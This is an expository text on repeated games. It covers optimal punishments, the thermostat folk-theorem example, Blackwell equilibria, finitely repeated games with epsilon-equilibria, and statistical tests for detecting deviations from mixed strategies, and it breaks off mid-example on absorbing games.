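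The proof uses the fact that, with discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, a deviation by Player 1 leads to a subgame-perfect continuation, which gives Player 1 at least their worst equilibrium payoff. Replacing that continuation with Player 1's worst equilibrium therefore makes the deviation no more attractive. The same argument applies to deviations from the punishment itself, so restarting it is enough. Abreu says there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime," meaning that the same punishment works for every deviation by a given player.

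For the game in the table, a code with three paths and a public coin supports mutual A for every β of at least 2/3. No subgame-perfect equilibrium supports mutual A at a lower β.

- On the intended path, both play A.
- If Player 1 deviates, Player 1 plays A and Player 2 plays D for ever.
- If Player 2 deviates, both play D for a round and then toss the coin. Heads returns them to mutual A, and tails means another round of D.

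When β ≥ 2/3, player 1 is willing to punish because refusing leads to a payoff of 1 forever, and punishing is worth at least that much.

Abreu's theorem assumes that players choose simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that it can fail when some players see others' moves and respond within the same round. A revised version, *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2015), has a simple example with an entrant, an incumbent and two rounds. In the first round, the entrant can stay out or enter with product M or product R:

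| First round | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 11 |
| Entrant enters with M, incumbent gives way | 6 | 6 |
| Entrant enters with M, incumbent fights | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant enters with R | 3 | 3 |

In the second round, they play a coordination game with three pure equilibria, in which both get 6, both get 4 or both get 2. Under the suggested joint strategy, the entrant stays out and both then play the equilibrium that gives them 6, so the entrant gets 6 in total.

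If the incumbent gave way to M, the entrant would get at least 6 + 2 = 8, so the incumbent must fight. Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1, so the second-round payoff must be higher after a fight than after giving way. A payoff of 4 after a fight and 2 after giving way is enough, and the entrant then gets only 1 + 4 = 5 from entering with M. But the players' interests coincide in the second round, so any reward for the incumbent also rewards the entrant. After R, the second-round payoff must therefore be 2, because with 4 the entrant would get 3 + 4 = 7 and would enter with R. A code works if it distinguishes M from R in this way, but not if it has a single response to the entrant's deviations.

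Conflicting interests can cause the same failure. In another of the paper's examples, a briber splits 10 between two officials, and the bribe fails only if both refuse. Their reward for refusing is future cooperation, worth 20 per round to the two of them together. If the reward can't depend on the bribe, an equal split is best. Since either official may have been offered the full 10, refusal then requires β ≥ 1/2. If the official who turned down the larger bribe gets the larger share, β ≥ 1/3 is enough.

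Tailored punishments can also look odd. The paper considers two partners who each invest in a joint project every round, and then one offers the other a share of the revenue. Suppose the revenue is 4, each investment costs 1 and β = 1/2. The most generous offer the partners can sustain is then 2 per round. If the offer is between 1 and 2, the other partner accepts it but never invests again. If it is below 1, the other partner rejects it and the relationship resumes as before. A simple code can sustain an offer of at most 1.5.

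These differences matter mainly for impatient players. If players are patient enough, a small change in future payoffs outweighs any gain within a round, so they can usually support the same suggestion without such fine adjustments.

### The thermostat example

A thermostat example that circulated online in 2023 applies these methods to a suggestion nobody would want. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in their prison is the average of the dials, in degrees Celsius. Every prisoner wants it as low as possible. The suggestion is that everyone chooses 99, although in a single round each prisoner does best to choose 30 whatever the others do.

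A prisoner who turns the dial to 30 lowers the temperature to 98.31 for that round. If the other 99 respond by choosing 100, the deviator can keep the temperature at 99.3 by staying at 30. The others cannot make it any hotter for someone who responds as well as possible, so if the payoff is minus the temperature, the minmax value is −99.3. The suggested 99 degrees is slightly better than that, by just enough to make a threat possible.

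Whether the threat is credible depends on what happens after the first round of punishment. In one version that readers discussed, everyone chooses 100 forever once anyone has deviated. This is a Nash equilibrium when β is at least about 0.70, because deviating lowers the temperature by 0.69 for one round and raises it by at least 0.3 in every later round. It is not subgame perfect, because once the punishment has begun, the others choose 100 whatever happens, so each prisoner can lower the temperature by 0.7 in every round by choosing 30.

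In the original version, the agreed setting rises to 100 for one round after anyone chooses less than the agreed setting. This rule also applies during the punishment, so a prisoner who fails to punish causes another round at 100. Choosing 30 lowers the temperature now by 0.69 when the agreed setting is 99 and by 0.7 when it is 100. In both cases, it raises the temperature in the next round by 1. Neither deviation benefits the prisoner if β is at least 0.7, so this version passes the one-deviation test and is subgame perfect.

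A prisoner who stays at 30 never faces more than 99.3 degrees, so some readers argued that the strategy could not be an equilibrium. But a patient prisoner prefers one round at 100 followed by 99 for ever to 99.3 for ever. The rule is Fudenberg and Maskin's joint punishment with a hundred players. It works even though all the prisoners have identical payoffs, because setting every dial to 100 minmaxes everyone at once, which was impossible in the matching game. The same one-round punishment could also sustain any other common setting from 30 to 99.

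Critics of the example also objected that two prisoners can gain by deviating together. If both stay at 30 while the rest choose 100, the temperature is 98.6, so both are better off than under the suggestion. This is correct, but Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection only require that no single player can gain by deviating. The profile is not a *strong* Nash equilibrium, from which no group can profitably deviate. Defenders of the example replied that a slightly lower setting makes joint deviation harder, since at 98 it takes three prisoners to gain.

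*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the example, considers a single prisoner who stays at 30 regardless. The agreed setting is then 100 in every round, so the others cannot be punished further and can choose 30 as well. Subgame perfection does not account for this because it requires the others to keep expecting the stubborn prisoner to comply in the next round, however often that has been wrong. The reply also proposes a repair, in which the agreed setting starts lower and rises by one degree for each prisoner who deviated in the previous round. To withstand 10 stubborn prisoners, for example, it starts at 89. The repair works for up to about 30 stubborn prisoners. With only 70 complying, raising their dials by one degree raises the average by 0.7, which is exactly how much one prisoner can lower it by switching from 100 to 30.

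One reader simulated learners who chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random setting, and the suggested rule with its punishment. The learners occasionally switched strategies, favouring those that had earned more. In all ten runs, every learner was choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. Because the learners began with randomly chosen strategies, the runs are evidence that such learners would be unlikely to arrive at 99, but they don't show that prisoners who already expected one another to enforce it would abandon it. Defenders made the related point that folk theorems identify which outcomes can persist but don't predict which will arise.

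### Equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor

So far, the players have known the discount factor, but in practice they may know only that everyone is fairly patient. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study profiles that are subgame perfect for every discount factor above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. They call such a profile a *Blackwell equilibrium*, after David Blackwell's similar criterion for single-person decisions.

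Many of the constructions above meet the stricter standard, including reverting to a one-shot equilibrium and the two-round punishment in the game in the table, which works for every β above about 0.71. The thermostat rule also meets it, so the standard does not exclude terrible equilibria.

Punishments that require randomising often fail. Suppose a punisher must randomise between two actions, one of which has a payoff 1 lower than the other in the current round. The punisher will be willing to randomise only if the lower-payoff action brings a later benefit that exactly makes up the difference. Fudenberg and Maskin, and later Abreu and colleagues, supply this benefit by making the punisher's eventual reward depend on the action taken. If the reward is an extra 0.5 per round for ever, the lower-payoff action must raise the probability of getting it by about 0.020 when the discount factor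 β is 0.99, but by about 0.041 when β is 0.98. A scheme designed for one of these discount factors therefore makes the punisher strictly prefer one action at the other discount factor.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove that no other scheme avoids this. In a Blackwell equilibrium, all the actions over which a player randomises must give that player the same payoff in the current round. To prove this, they write the difference between the total payoffs from two such actions as a power series in the discount factor β, whose constant term is the difference between the current-round payoffs. The player must be indifferent between the two actions at every discount factor in an interval, so the series is 0 throughout that interval. All its coefficients must then be 0, including the constant term, so the current-round payoffs are equal.

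This restriction can make the harshest punishment unavailable. In one of their examples, Player 2 can hold Player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 by randomising equally between two actions, but the restriction rules this out because one of the actions always gives Player 2 a higher payoff. Randomising between actions that give Player 2 the same payoff can hold Player 1 only to 3/4, and a single action can hold Player 1 only to 1. The folk theorem still holds with 3/4 in place of the usual minmax value. In general, patient players can support any feasible payoffs above these modified minmax values if the payoffs can vary player by player.

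Far fewer outcomes can be sustained when players see only noisy signals of one another's actions. If the signals are public and the players have no public randomising device, then in almost all games they can play only combinations of actions in which nobody randomises, or equilibria of the one-shot game. If the signals are instead private and, given the actions, independent across players, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round.

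## Games with a known last round

Every punishment described so far relies on later rounds. If the players know that round 100 is the last, they can't punish a defection in that round, and this affects play back to round 1.

### How cooperation unravels

Suppose the players in the running example meet exactly 100 times and care about their total payoffs. By round 100, earlier payoffs are fixed. They add the same amount to a player's payoff in every cell of the last table, so they do not change which action the player prefers, as a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare points out. Both players therefore defect in round 100, whatever happened before. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. By this argument, called *backward induction*, the only subgame-perfect outcome is defection in every round, with an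 average payoff of 1 each.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, shows that constant defection is also the only Nash equilibrium outcome, so allowing threats that are not credible doesn't sustain cooperation. Suppose some equilibrium involved cooperation, and consider the last round in which a player cooperates. That player would gain 1 by defecting instead. The opponent couldn't punish this, because both players were already going to defect in all later rounds, which holds each of them to the minmax value.

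Cooperation also unravels if the players know only that the game will end by round 100 and may end sooner. If the game instead has a constant probability of ending after each round, the players face the same prospects after every round that doesn't end the game, so there is no last round from which to start backward induction. But a game can unravel even without a last round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which this happens because the discount factor declines over time. If the discount factor in the running example fell towards 0.3, it would eventually stay below the 1/3 that cooperation requires. Nobody would cooperate from then on, and backward induction would rule out cooperation in the earlier rounds.

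### Accepting a small average gain

Now suppose that the players care about their average payoff over T rounds and don't bother to deviate for a gain of ε or less. The suggestion is grim trigger, with defection as the punishment. A player who complies earns 3T in total. A player who first defects in round k earns 3 in each earlier round, 4 in round k and 1 in each later round, for a total of

3(k − 1) + 4 + (T − k) = 3T + 1 − 2(T − k).

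A player who deviates gains 1 and then loses 2 in each remaining round. Deviating is therefore profitable only in the last round, where the player gains 1 in total, or 1/T on average, so the incentive gap is 1/T. The table shows how different deviations change a player's average payoff.

| Rounds (T) | First defects in the last round | First defects in the round before | First defects in round 1 |
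|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| 100 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −1.97 |
| 1,000 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −1.997 |

The outcome gap is 0 because players who comply receive the full 3. An allowance of 0.1 raises payoffs only to 1.2 in a single play, but it is enough for full cooperation over ten rounds.

Roy Radner introduced this approach in 1980, in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*. In his model, a fixed number of firms each choose how much to produce in every round, and the price depends on their total output. The firms can form a cartel that restricts output to keep the price high, but each member is tempted to produce more. Radner proved that if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given time. If the number of firms is large relative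 to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

The more firms a cartel has, the more each can gain, relative to its usual profit, by leaving in the last round. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. A firm that leaves an n-firm cartel in the last round then gains an extra (n − 1)²/(4n) times its usual profit per round. This is an eighth of a round's profit with 2 firms, but more than 24 rounds' profit with 100 firms. For the gain, averaged over all rounds, to stay below 1% of the usual profit per round, the industry must last 13 rounds with 2 firms and about 2,450 with 100.

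Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, applied the idea to a principal and an agent, such as an owner and a manager. If both prefer an efficient one-period arrangement to a one-period equilibrium, then for every ε > 0, a sufficiently long relationship has an ε-equilibrium in which each party's average payoff is no more than ε below its payoff under the arrangement. In this ε-equilibrium, neither party can gain more than ε by deviating.

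### Measuring the gain at the moment of deviation

The main objection to this approach is that a gain that is small on average can still be large when the player has the chance to take it. In the last round of the running example, defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4, however many rounds came before. The total gain that an average allowance permits also grows with the length of the game. Over 1,000 rounds, an allowance of 0.01 per round permits a total gain of 10.

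*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) points out that discounting creates the same problem. With β = 0.9 and 45 rounds, the gain of 1 from defecting in the last round is worth less than 0.01 at the start of the game. Radner's definition uses the value at the start, so cooperation in all 45 rounds counts as an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01. The paper instead defines a *contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium* as a profile in which, after every history, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy from then on, with the gain valued at that point.

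Under this definition, players who do not randomise never cooperate if ε is below 1. Cooperating in the last round lowers a player's payoff by 1, which is more than ε, so both players defect in that round, and backward induction rules out cooperation in the earlier rounds as before. Players who randomise can cooperate in the last round with probability at most ε, as in a single play.

The stricter definition is useful when an adviser is unsure of the payoffs. Mailath and colleagues prove that a profile without randomising meets it exactly when the profile is subgame perfect in some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2. To make last-round cooperation an exact equilibrium in the running example, we would have to raise the payoff from mutual cooperation and lower the lone defector's payoff until both were 3.5. An adviser who knows the payoffs to within 0.005 can rule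 out those values.

It is also unclear why players would settle for an approximate best response. Under Radner's definition, a player must expect the opponent to pass up a gain of 1 in the last round. That expectation makes sense if both players chose their whole strategies in advance and cannot revise them, but then there is little reason to insist on subgame perfection. Mailath and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with their own definition, since a player who can verify that a plan is within ε of the best has usually calculated enough to find the best plan.

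Radner also proposed a compromise that averages the gain over the remaining rounds. With an allowance of 0.1, players who do not randomise must defect in the last nine rounds, because a gain of 1 spread over nine rounds or fewer exceeds 0.1. They can cooperate in every round before that. Each then averages 2.82 in a game of 100 rounds and about 2.98 in one of 1,000. The outcome gap is 18/T.

Another option is to limit the *total* gain from deviating, however long the game is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the limit must be at least 1 for players to cooperate with certainty in the last round. Chou and Geanakoplos showed in 1988 that any positive limit is enough in games where actions vary continuously, if the one-shot equilibrium is inefficient and the players are patient. According to Benoît and Krishna, long games of this kind have approximate equilibria close to any feasible payoffs above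 the minmax values, apart from complications when several players have equivalent interests.

A tiny allowance can let two firms cooperate fully a few rounds before the end. Suppose that production is free and the price is 1 minus total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If both produce 0.01 less in the last round, each earns about 0.0031 more, while the best deviation gains only 0.000225. Firms that ignore a gain of 0.000225 can therefore reward each other with 0.0031 for complying in earlier rounds. The threat of losing this reward lets each firm cut output by 0.037 in the second-to-last round, which adds to the reward for complying before that. By the fourth round from the end, they can produce the amount that maximises their joint profit.

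### Using several one-shot equilibria

Players need no allowance at all if the base game has suitable equilibria to choose from in the final rounds. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, gives this example:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D | Player 2 plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays E** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

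Mutual C is not an equilibrium of a single play, because a player can raise their payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to E. Mutual D, which gives each player 4, and mutual E, which gives each player 1, are both equilibria.

Suppose the game has two rounds. The suggestion is to play C in the first round, then D if both played C and E otherwise. Play in the second round is always a one-shot equilibrium, so the threat to play E is credible. In the first round, complying is worth 5 + 4β and the best deviation is worth 6 + β. Complying is at least as good if β ≥ 1/3, so the suggestion is then an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium.

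With T rounds, the players can choose C in every round except the last and then choose D. If they don't discount, each averages 5 − 1/T per round. The outcome gap relative to playing C throughout is 1/T and the incentive gap is 0, the reverse of Radner's solution to the prisoner's dilemma.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem based on this idea. Gossner (1995), in *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies*, states its two conditions:

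- For each player, the base game has two Nash equilibria that give that player different payoffs.
- The feasible payoffs satisfy full dimensionality, the condition that Fudenberg and Maskin used to reward punishers.

Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a length beyond which players can get within ε of any feasible and individually rational average payoffs. The equilibria are exact and subgame perfect, so ε measures only how far the players' average payoffs are from the target. The original theorem assumes that players can see the probabilities with which others randomise. Gossner removes this assumption by having players test the punishers' record of play.

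*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith 1995) summarises the proof, which reserves a fixed number of final rounds for rewards. In these rounds, the players normally cycle through each player's favourite one-shot equilibria. If someone deviates near the end, they play the deviator's worst one-shot equilibrium instead. They can punish earlier deviations as in an infinitely repeated game, because enough rounds remain. Suppose a late deviation can gain at most 60, and switching equilibria lowers the deviator's payoff by 3 per round. Just over 20 final rounds are then enough, which is about 20% of a 100-round game but only about 2% of a 1,000-round game.

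Smith shows that a player who gets the same payoff in every one-shot equilibrium can sometimes still be punished. In his three-player example, Players 1 and 2 get 2 in every one-shot equilibrium, while Player 3 gets either 2 or 3. The final rounds can therefore reward Player 3 for choosing an otherwise unattractive action beforehand. While Player 3 does so, the best that Player 2 can do in equilibrium drops to 1, which gives the players a way to punish Player 2. They can then use Players 2 and 3 together to influence Player 1. Without discounting, Player 2 has more than one subgame-perfect payoff if the game has at least 5 rounds, and Player 1 does if it has at least 19. If no such sequence of steps reaches a player, that player gets the same average payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game.

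Threats to play a bad equilibrium may fail if the players can talk after a deviation. In Ray's example, both would rather play D than carry out the punishment, so they might agree to forget the deviation. If they expect to do this, a player can deviate in the first round without being punished. Benoit and Krishna (1993) study equilibria that survive such agreements in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*. As the game gets longer, the payoffs from these equilibria approach either a single payoff combination or a connected set of efficient ones, where no player can get more without another getting less.

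### Nash threats and deposits

A unique one-shot equilibrium rules out this method under subgame perfection, but not always under Nash equilibrium. In the game from Osborne and Rubinstein, Players 1 and 2 get 2 and 3 if both play A, and 1 and 5 in the only one-shot equilibrium. Suppose they both play A in the first of two rounds and play this equilibrium in the second. Player 2 then gets 8 in total. If Player 2 deviates in the first round, the deviation yields 5, but Player 1 can then limit Player 2 to 1 by playing D, for a total of 6. Player 1 has no profitable deviation either, so the suggestion is an exact Nash equilibrium, although Player 1's threat to play D is not credible.

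Benoit and Krishna proved the corresponding folk theorem in 1987. It holds if, for each player, some one-shot equilibrium gives that player more than their minmax value, because the players can threaten to replace those equilibria with minmax punishment in the final rounds. Smith says his chain condition is also necessary for Nash equilibria, arguing that a player whom no chain reaches always gets their one-shot equilibrium payoff. The two-round example contradicts this, since Player 2 averages 4 instead of 5.

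The prisoner's dilemma meets neither theorem's conditions, because its only equilibrium gives each player exactly the minmax value. However, the players can add a final stage that has several equilibria. In a scheme from Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper, the players put money into a joint account and divide it after the last round. Each names a division, and they receive the money only if their proposals match. Every division is an equilibrium of this stage, even one that gives a player nothing, because naming a different division would also leave that player with nothing.

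In the running example, a deposit of 2 each is enough if the players don't discount. They split the total of 4 equally if both always cooperated, and the first player to defect alone gets none of it. A player who defects alone in the last round then gains 1 but loses the deposit of 2. Both players can therefore cooperate in every round and recover their deposits, with an incentive gap and an outcome gap of 0.

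## Testing whether a player is randomising as suggested

If the suggestion is to randomise, the other players can't tell from a single action whether a player is following it. They have to judge from a longer record, and they will sometimes be wrong. Anti-doping agencies face the same problem. Capitaine and colleagues give the example of the Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency uses to track an athlete's biological measurements over time. Sanctions follow once the record is too unlikely for a clean athlete.

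### A coin that should be fair

Suppose Player 1 should toss a fair coin in every round to choose heads or tails, but would earn more by choosing heads more often. Player 2 sees the choices but not the coin, so Player 2 counts the heads over a fixed number of rounds and raises an alarm if there are too many. Player 2 can raise a false alarm or make the opposite error, a *missed deviation*, in which Player 1 deviates and no alarm follows. The table gives the probability of each error, assuming that Player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.6 when deviating.

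| Rounds | Heads needed for an alarm | False alarm | Missed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 4% | 38% |
| 266 | 147 | 5% | 5% |
| 500 | 269 | 5% | 0.2% |

The figure of 266 rounds follows from the standard deviation of the share of heads, which over n rounds is 0.5/√n if Player 1 complies and about 0.49/√n if Player 1 deviates. To keep both errors at 5%, the limit must lie 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5 and 1.645 below 0.6. These two distances must add up to 0.1, so 1.645 × (0.5 + 0.49)/√n = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 266.

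Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. If Player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.51, the same calculation gives about 27,000 rounds, because a deviation a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many observations. Player 2 can raise the limit to reduce false alarms, but, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, this also lengthens the *detection time*, the number of rounds between the start of a deviation and the alarm.

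False alarms also accumulate. If Player 2 keeps repeating the 266-round test, the probability of at least one false alarm exceeds one half after 14 tests. If the players respond to an alarm with permanent punishment, their cooperation will probably end within 4,000 rounds even if both comply.

### Test, then punish

The test-then-punish strategy of Capitaine and colleagues is grim trigger, except that punishment starts when a test raises an alarm rather than when a deviation is observed. The players discount future payoffs at the same rate, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each round, the players test every player's record of actions. They all see the same records and use the same tests, so they always get the same results. After the first alarm, everyone switches permanently to an agreed Nash equilibrium of the base game, whichever player set off the alarm.

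The first condition on the tests limits false alarms. If everyone complies, the probability that a given player's test ever raises an alarm during the infinite game must be at most γ/N, where N is the number of players. The probability of any false alarm is then at most γ.

The second condition is that, for deviations larger than ε, the expected detection time stays below some finite number τ. The size of a deviation is the total probability that a player shifts from some actions to others, so choosing heads with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 is a deviation of size 0.1. A test can detect every deviation with probability 1 and still fail this condition, because its expected detection time can be infinite. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) describes such a test.

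The tests need not catch deviations of size ε or less, because these gain little. Moving probability from one action to another can raise a player's expected payoff by at most the amount moved times the difference between the two actions' payoffs. That difference is at most 1, so a deviation of size ε gains at most ε per round, and at most ε as a weighted average over all rounds. An alarm can only reduce the gain. The actual gain is often smaller than this bound. If both players in the running example should cooperate with probability 0.9 and one uses 0.88, that player gains 0.02 in the original units, or 0.005 after dividing by 4 to fit the scale.

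### How large the two gaps are

As in the condition for grim trigger, v is the promised payoff, b the best possible payoff in a round and w the payoff under punishment, with v at least w. The main theorem says that the payoff bounds of (1 − γ)v and v, and the limit of ε + γ on the gain from deviations that the tests cover, hold if

β^τ ≥ (b − (1 − γ)v) / (b − w)

for every player.

The payoff bounds follow from the limit on false alarms. With probability at least 1 − γ, there is never an alarm and the player gets v throughout. Otherwise, the player gets v until the alarm and w afterwards, where 0 ≤ w ≤ v.

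A player who makes a large deviation gets at most b per round before the alarm and w after it. If the alarm came after exactly τ rounds, this would be worth at most

(1 − β^τ)b + β^τw.

Randomness in the detection time doesn't help the deviator because, with discounting, the deviator gains less from an alarm that comes ten rounds late than they lose from one that comes ten rounds early. The patience condition ensures that the expression is at most (1 − γ)v, which is no more than the player gets by complying, so large deviations gain nothing.

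The incentive gap comes entirely from small deviations. They yield at most v + ε, while complying yields at least (1 − γ)v, so the gain is at most ε + γv. The γv term arises because even a compliant player risks a false alarm. A player might reduce that risk by slightly favouring whichever action is behind in the count, which keeps the record more even than chance would.

For a numerical example, divide the payoffs of the running example by 4, so that b = 1 and w = 0.25, and suppose that a suggestion that involves randomising promises v = 0.75. If players see deviations at once, cooperation requires β ≥ 1/3. Now let γ = 0.05 and τ = 200. The right-hand side of the condition is (1 − 0.7125)/0.75 ≈ 0.383, so β must be at least the 200th root of 0.383, which is about 0.995. (Strictly, the exponent should be τ + 1, since punishment starts in the round after the alarm, but this changes only the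 fifth decimal place.)

If we read β as the probability that the players meet again, they must now expect about 209 meetings, compared with 1.5 when they see deviations at once. The required number grows roughly in proportion to the detection time, which grows quickly as ε shrinks. Players can therefore reduce the incentive gap only if they are much more patient.

As in Friedman's theorem, the punishment is a one-shot equilibrium, so it can't support payoffs below those of that equilibrium.

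### A test that stays valid at every round

The first of the two tests that Capitaine and colleagues propose works like a series of bets. Player 2 starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets all of it on Player 1's next action in every round, at odds that are fair if Player 1 complies. Player 2 divides the stake between the actions according to how often Player 1 has chosen them so far. After each round, the stake is multiplied by

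(estimated probability of the action) / (suggested probability of the action).

The estimate after t rounds is (number of times Player 1 chose the action + 1)/(t + K), where K is the number of available actions.

If Player 1 complies, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the estimate. With a fair coin, for example, an estimate of 0.7 for heads gives a multiplier of 1.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the stake in such a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The players raise an alarm when the stake reaches N/γ, so the test meets the first condition however long they play. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid* because its false-alarm guarantee holds even if someone checks the result after every round.

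With two players and γ = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 40. If Player 1 always chooses heads, the stake after n rounds is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which is 28.4 after eight rounds and 51.2 after nine. If 60% of Player 1's choices are heads, the stake takes a little over 300 rounds to reach 40.

Some of those 300 rounds are needed to learn how Player 1 is deviating. According to *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, a test designed for one particular deviation can detect it in about log(1/α)/KL observations when the permitted false-alarm probability α is small. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per observation. It is about 0.020 for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50%, so with α = 1/40 the formula gives about 183 rounds.

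Capitaine and colleagues prove a much weaker bound on the expected detection time:

10 log(1/γ)/ε² + C(1 + |log p|)/ε⁵.

Here p is the smallest probability that the suggestion gives to any action, and C is an unspecified constant. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 3,000 rounds and the second is about 170,000 times C. The bound shows that the expected detection time is finite, but the players could not use it to justify a figure such as τ = 200.

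The proof of this bound covers only *stationary* deviations, in which a player chooses different probabilities at the start and keeps to them. A player who has complied for a long time has an advantage in this test, because the estimates use the whole record and the stake tends to shrink during compliance. If Player 1 has chosen heads exactly 500 times in the first 1,000 rounds, the stake is about 0.04, and Player 1 can then choose heads 126 times in a row before the alarm, compared with 9 times at the start. The strategy is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium against stationary deviations, but it isn't subgame perfect, because after some histories a player can deviate for a long time before anyone responds.

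### Testing in batches

The second test divides the game into batches of L rounds. After each batch, the players compare how often each player chose each action in it with the suggested probabilities. If the absolute differences for any player add up to δ or more, the players switch to the punishment permanently. Otherwise they start a new batch and ignore the old record, so nobody can build up an advantage by complying for a long time.

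The test only has to ensure that a player who passes has taken each action about as often as suggested, not that they really randomised. The opponents randomise independently of what the player does, so the player's expected payoff in a batch depends on how often they take each action and, because of discounting, on the order. A player who alternates between heads and tails will pass, but gains almost nothing. Capitaine and colleagues show that no sequence of actions that passes can earn more than v + δ + 3(1 − βᴸ) per round. The δ comes from small differences in frequency, and the last term comes from taking the most profitable actions early in the batch. The bound applies to every deviation that passes, including those that respond to the history of play.

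If everyone complies, the probability of a false alarm in a batch is at most

2KN exp(−2Lδ²/K²).

Longer batches reduce false alarms but give a deviator more time before the check. A larger δ also reduces false alarms but allows larger deviations.

For two players with two actions each, the paper's formulas give an incentive gap just under 0.1 with δ = 0.045, batches of L = 12,100 rounds and a discount factor of β ≈ 0.9999992. A player who should toss a fair coin then triggers the alarm if the number of heads in a batch differs from the expected 6,050 by at least 273. Players with this discount factor would have to expect to meet about 1.2 million times. The paper's general recipe for the same gap is far more conservative, with batches of about 1.1 million rounds and a discount factor between three and six billionths below 1.

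The recipe also limits how patient the players may be. For a given batch length, more patient players care about more batches, and each batch adds another risk of a false alarm. If the suggestion involves randomising and δ is not too large, a false alarm will eventually occur with probability 1. In the example with 12,100 rounds, however, the expected wait is at least 26,000 batches. Payoffs that far in the future have almost no weight, so compliant players still receive more than 98% of the promised payoff. Capitaine and colleagues note that players who are risk-averse, or who object to punishing the innocent, may still prefer the anytime-valid test.

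The batch strategy satisfies a high-probability form of subgame perfection. If everyone has complied, then at any time there is a probability of at least 1 − q that play has reached a history after which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The exceptions include batches in which a compliant player happens to get so many heads early on that the record can no longer pass. Punishment is then certain, so the player may as well take the most profitable action until the batch ends. Full subgame perfection would rule out profitable deviations after these histories too. The punishment is credible because it is a permanent return to a one-shot equilibrium.

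### Why it is hard to have both guarantees

No test can both keep the total probability of a false alarm below γ and detect every kind of large deviation within a limited time. Suppose Player 1 chooses heads for certain in the first round and complies from then on. This is a large deviation in that round, but a compliant player also starts with heads half the time. If a test's false-alarm probability is at most 0.05, its false-alarm probability for compliant players who start with heads is at most 0.1, so it misses this deviation at least 90% of the time. The deviation gains very little, at most 1 − β, which is why the batch test can succeed by limiting the gain from deviations instead of detecting them all.

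Deviations that start late and then continue are harder to detect. A test with a total false-alarm allowance of γ has to spread it over infinitely many possible starting times, so later ones get a smaller share and an alarm for them requires more evidence. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) compare this guarantee with a weaker one, which only requires the average time until a false alarm to be long. They find that the stricter guarantee adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. If the extra evidence required equals that logarithm, detecting a coin's change from 50% to 60% heads takes about 340 more rounds each time the starting time increases a thousandfold.

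Saha and Ramdas study observers who don't know the original distribution, for whom the stricter guarantee makes the average delay infinite. Players who know the suggested probabilities avoid this problem, but their delay still grows without limit as deviations start later. So for any fixed discount factor, a profitable deviation that starts late enough will go unpunished for long enough to be worthwhile at the time. The gain is tiny when discounted to the start of the game, so it matters much more for subgame perfection than for Nash equilibrium.

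The batch test keeps the detection time constant by accepting the same risk of a false alarm in every batch. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden, no single procedure is best for every starting time, even under the weaker guarantee.

### When a deviation can end the game

Game theorists had already used statistical tests in *absorbing games*, in which some combinations of actions end the game with fixed payoffs. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* has an example in which Player 1 can continue or quit in each round, while Player 2 chooses L or R:

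| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 continues** | next round | next round |
| **Player 1 quits** | game ends with 1, 0 | game ends with 0, 1 |

Suppose both players get 0 if Player 1 never quits. Under the suggested strategies, in every round Player 2 tosses a fair coin between L and R and Player 1 quits with a small probability q, so each player expects 1/2. Player 2 wants the game to end on R. If Player 2 chooses R too often, Player 1 can respond by never quitting, but only if the game has not already ended.

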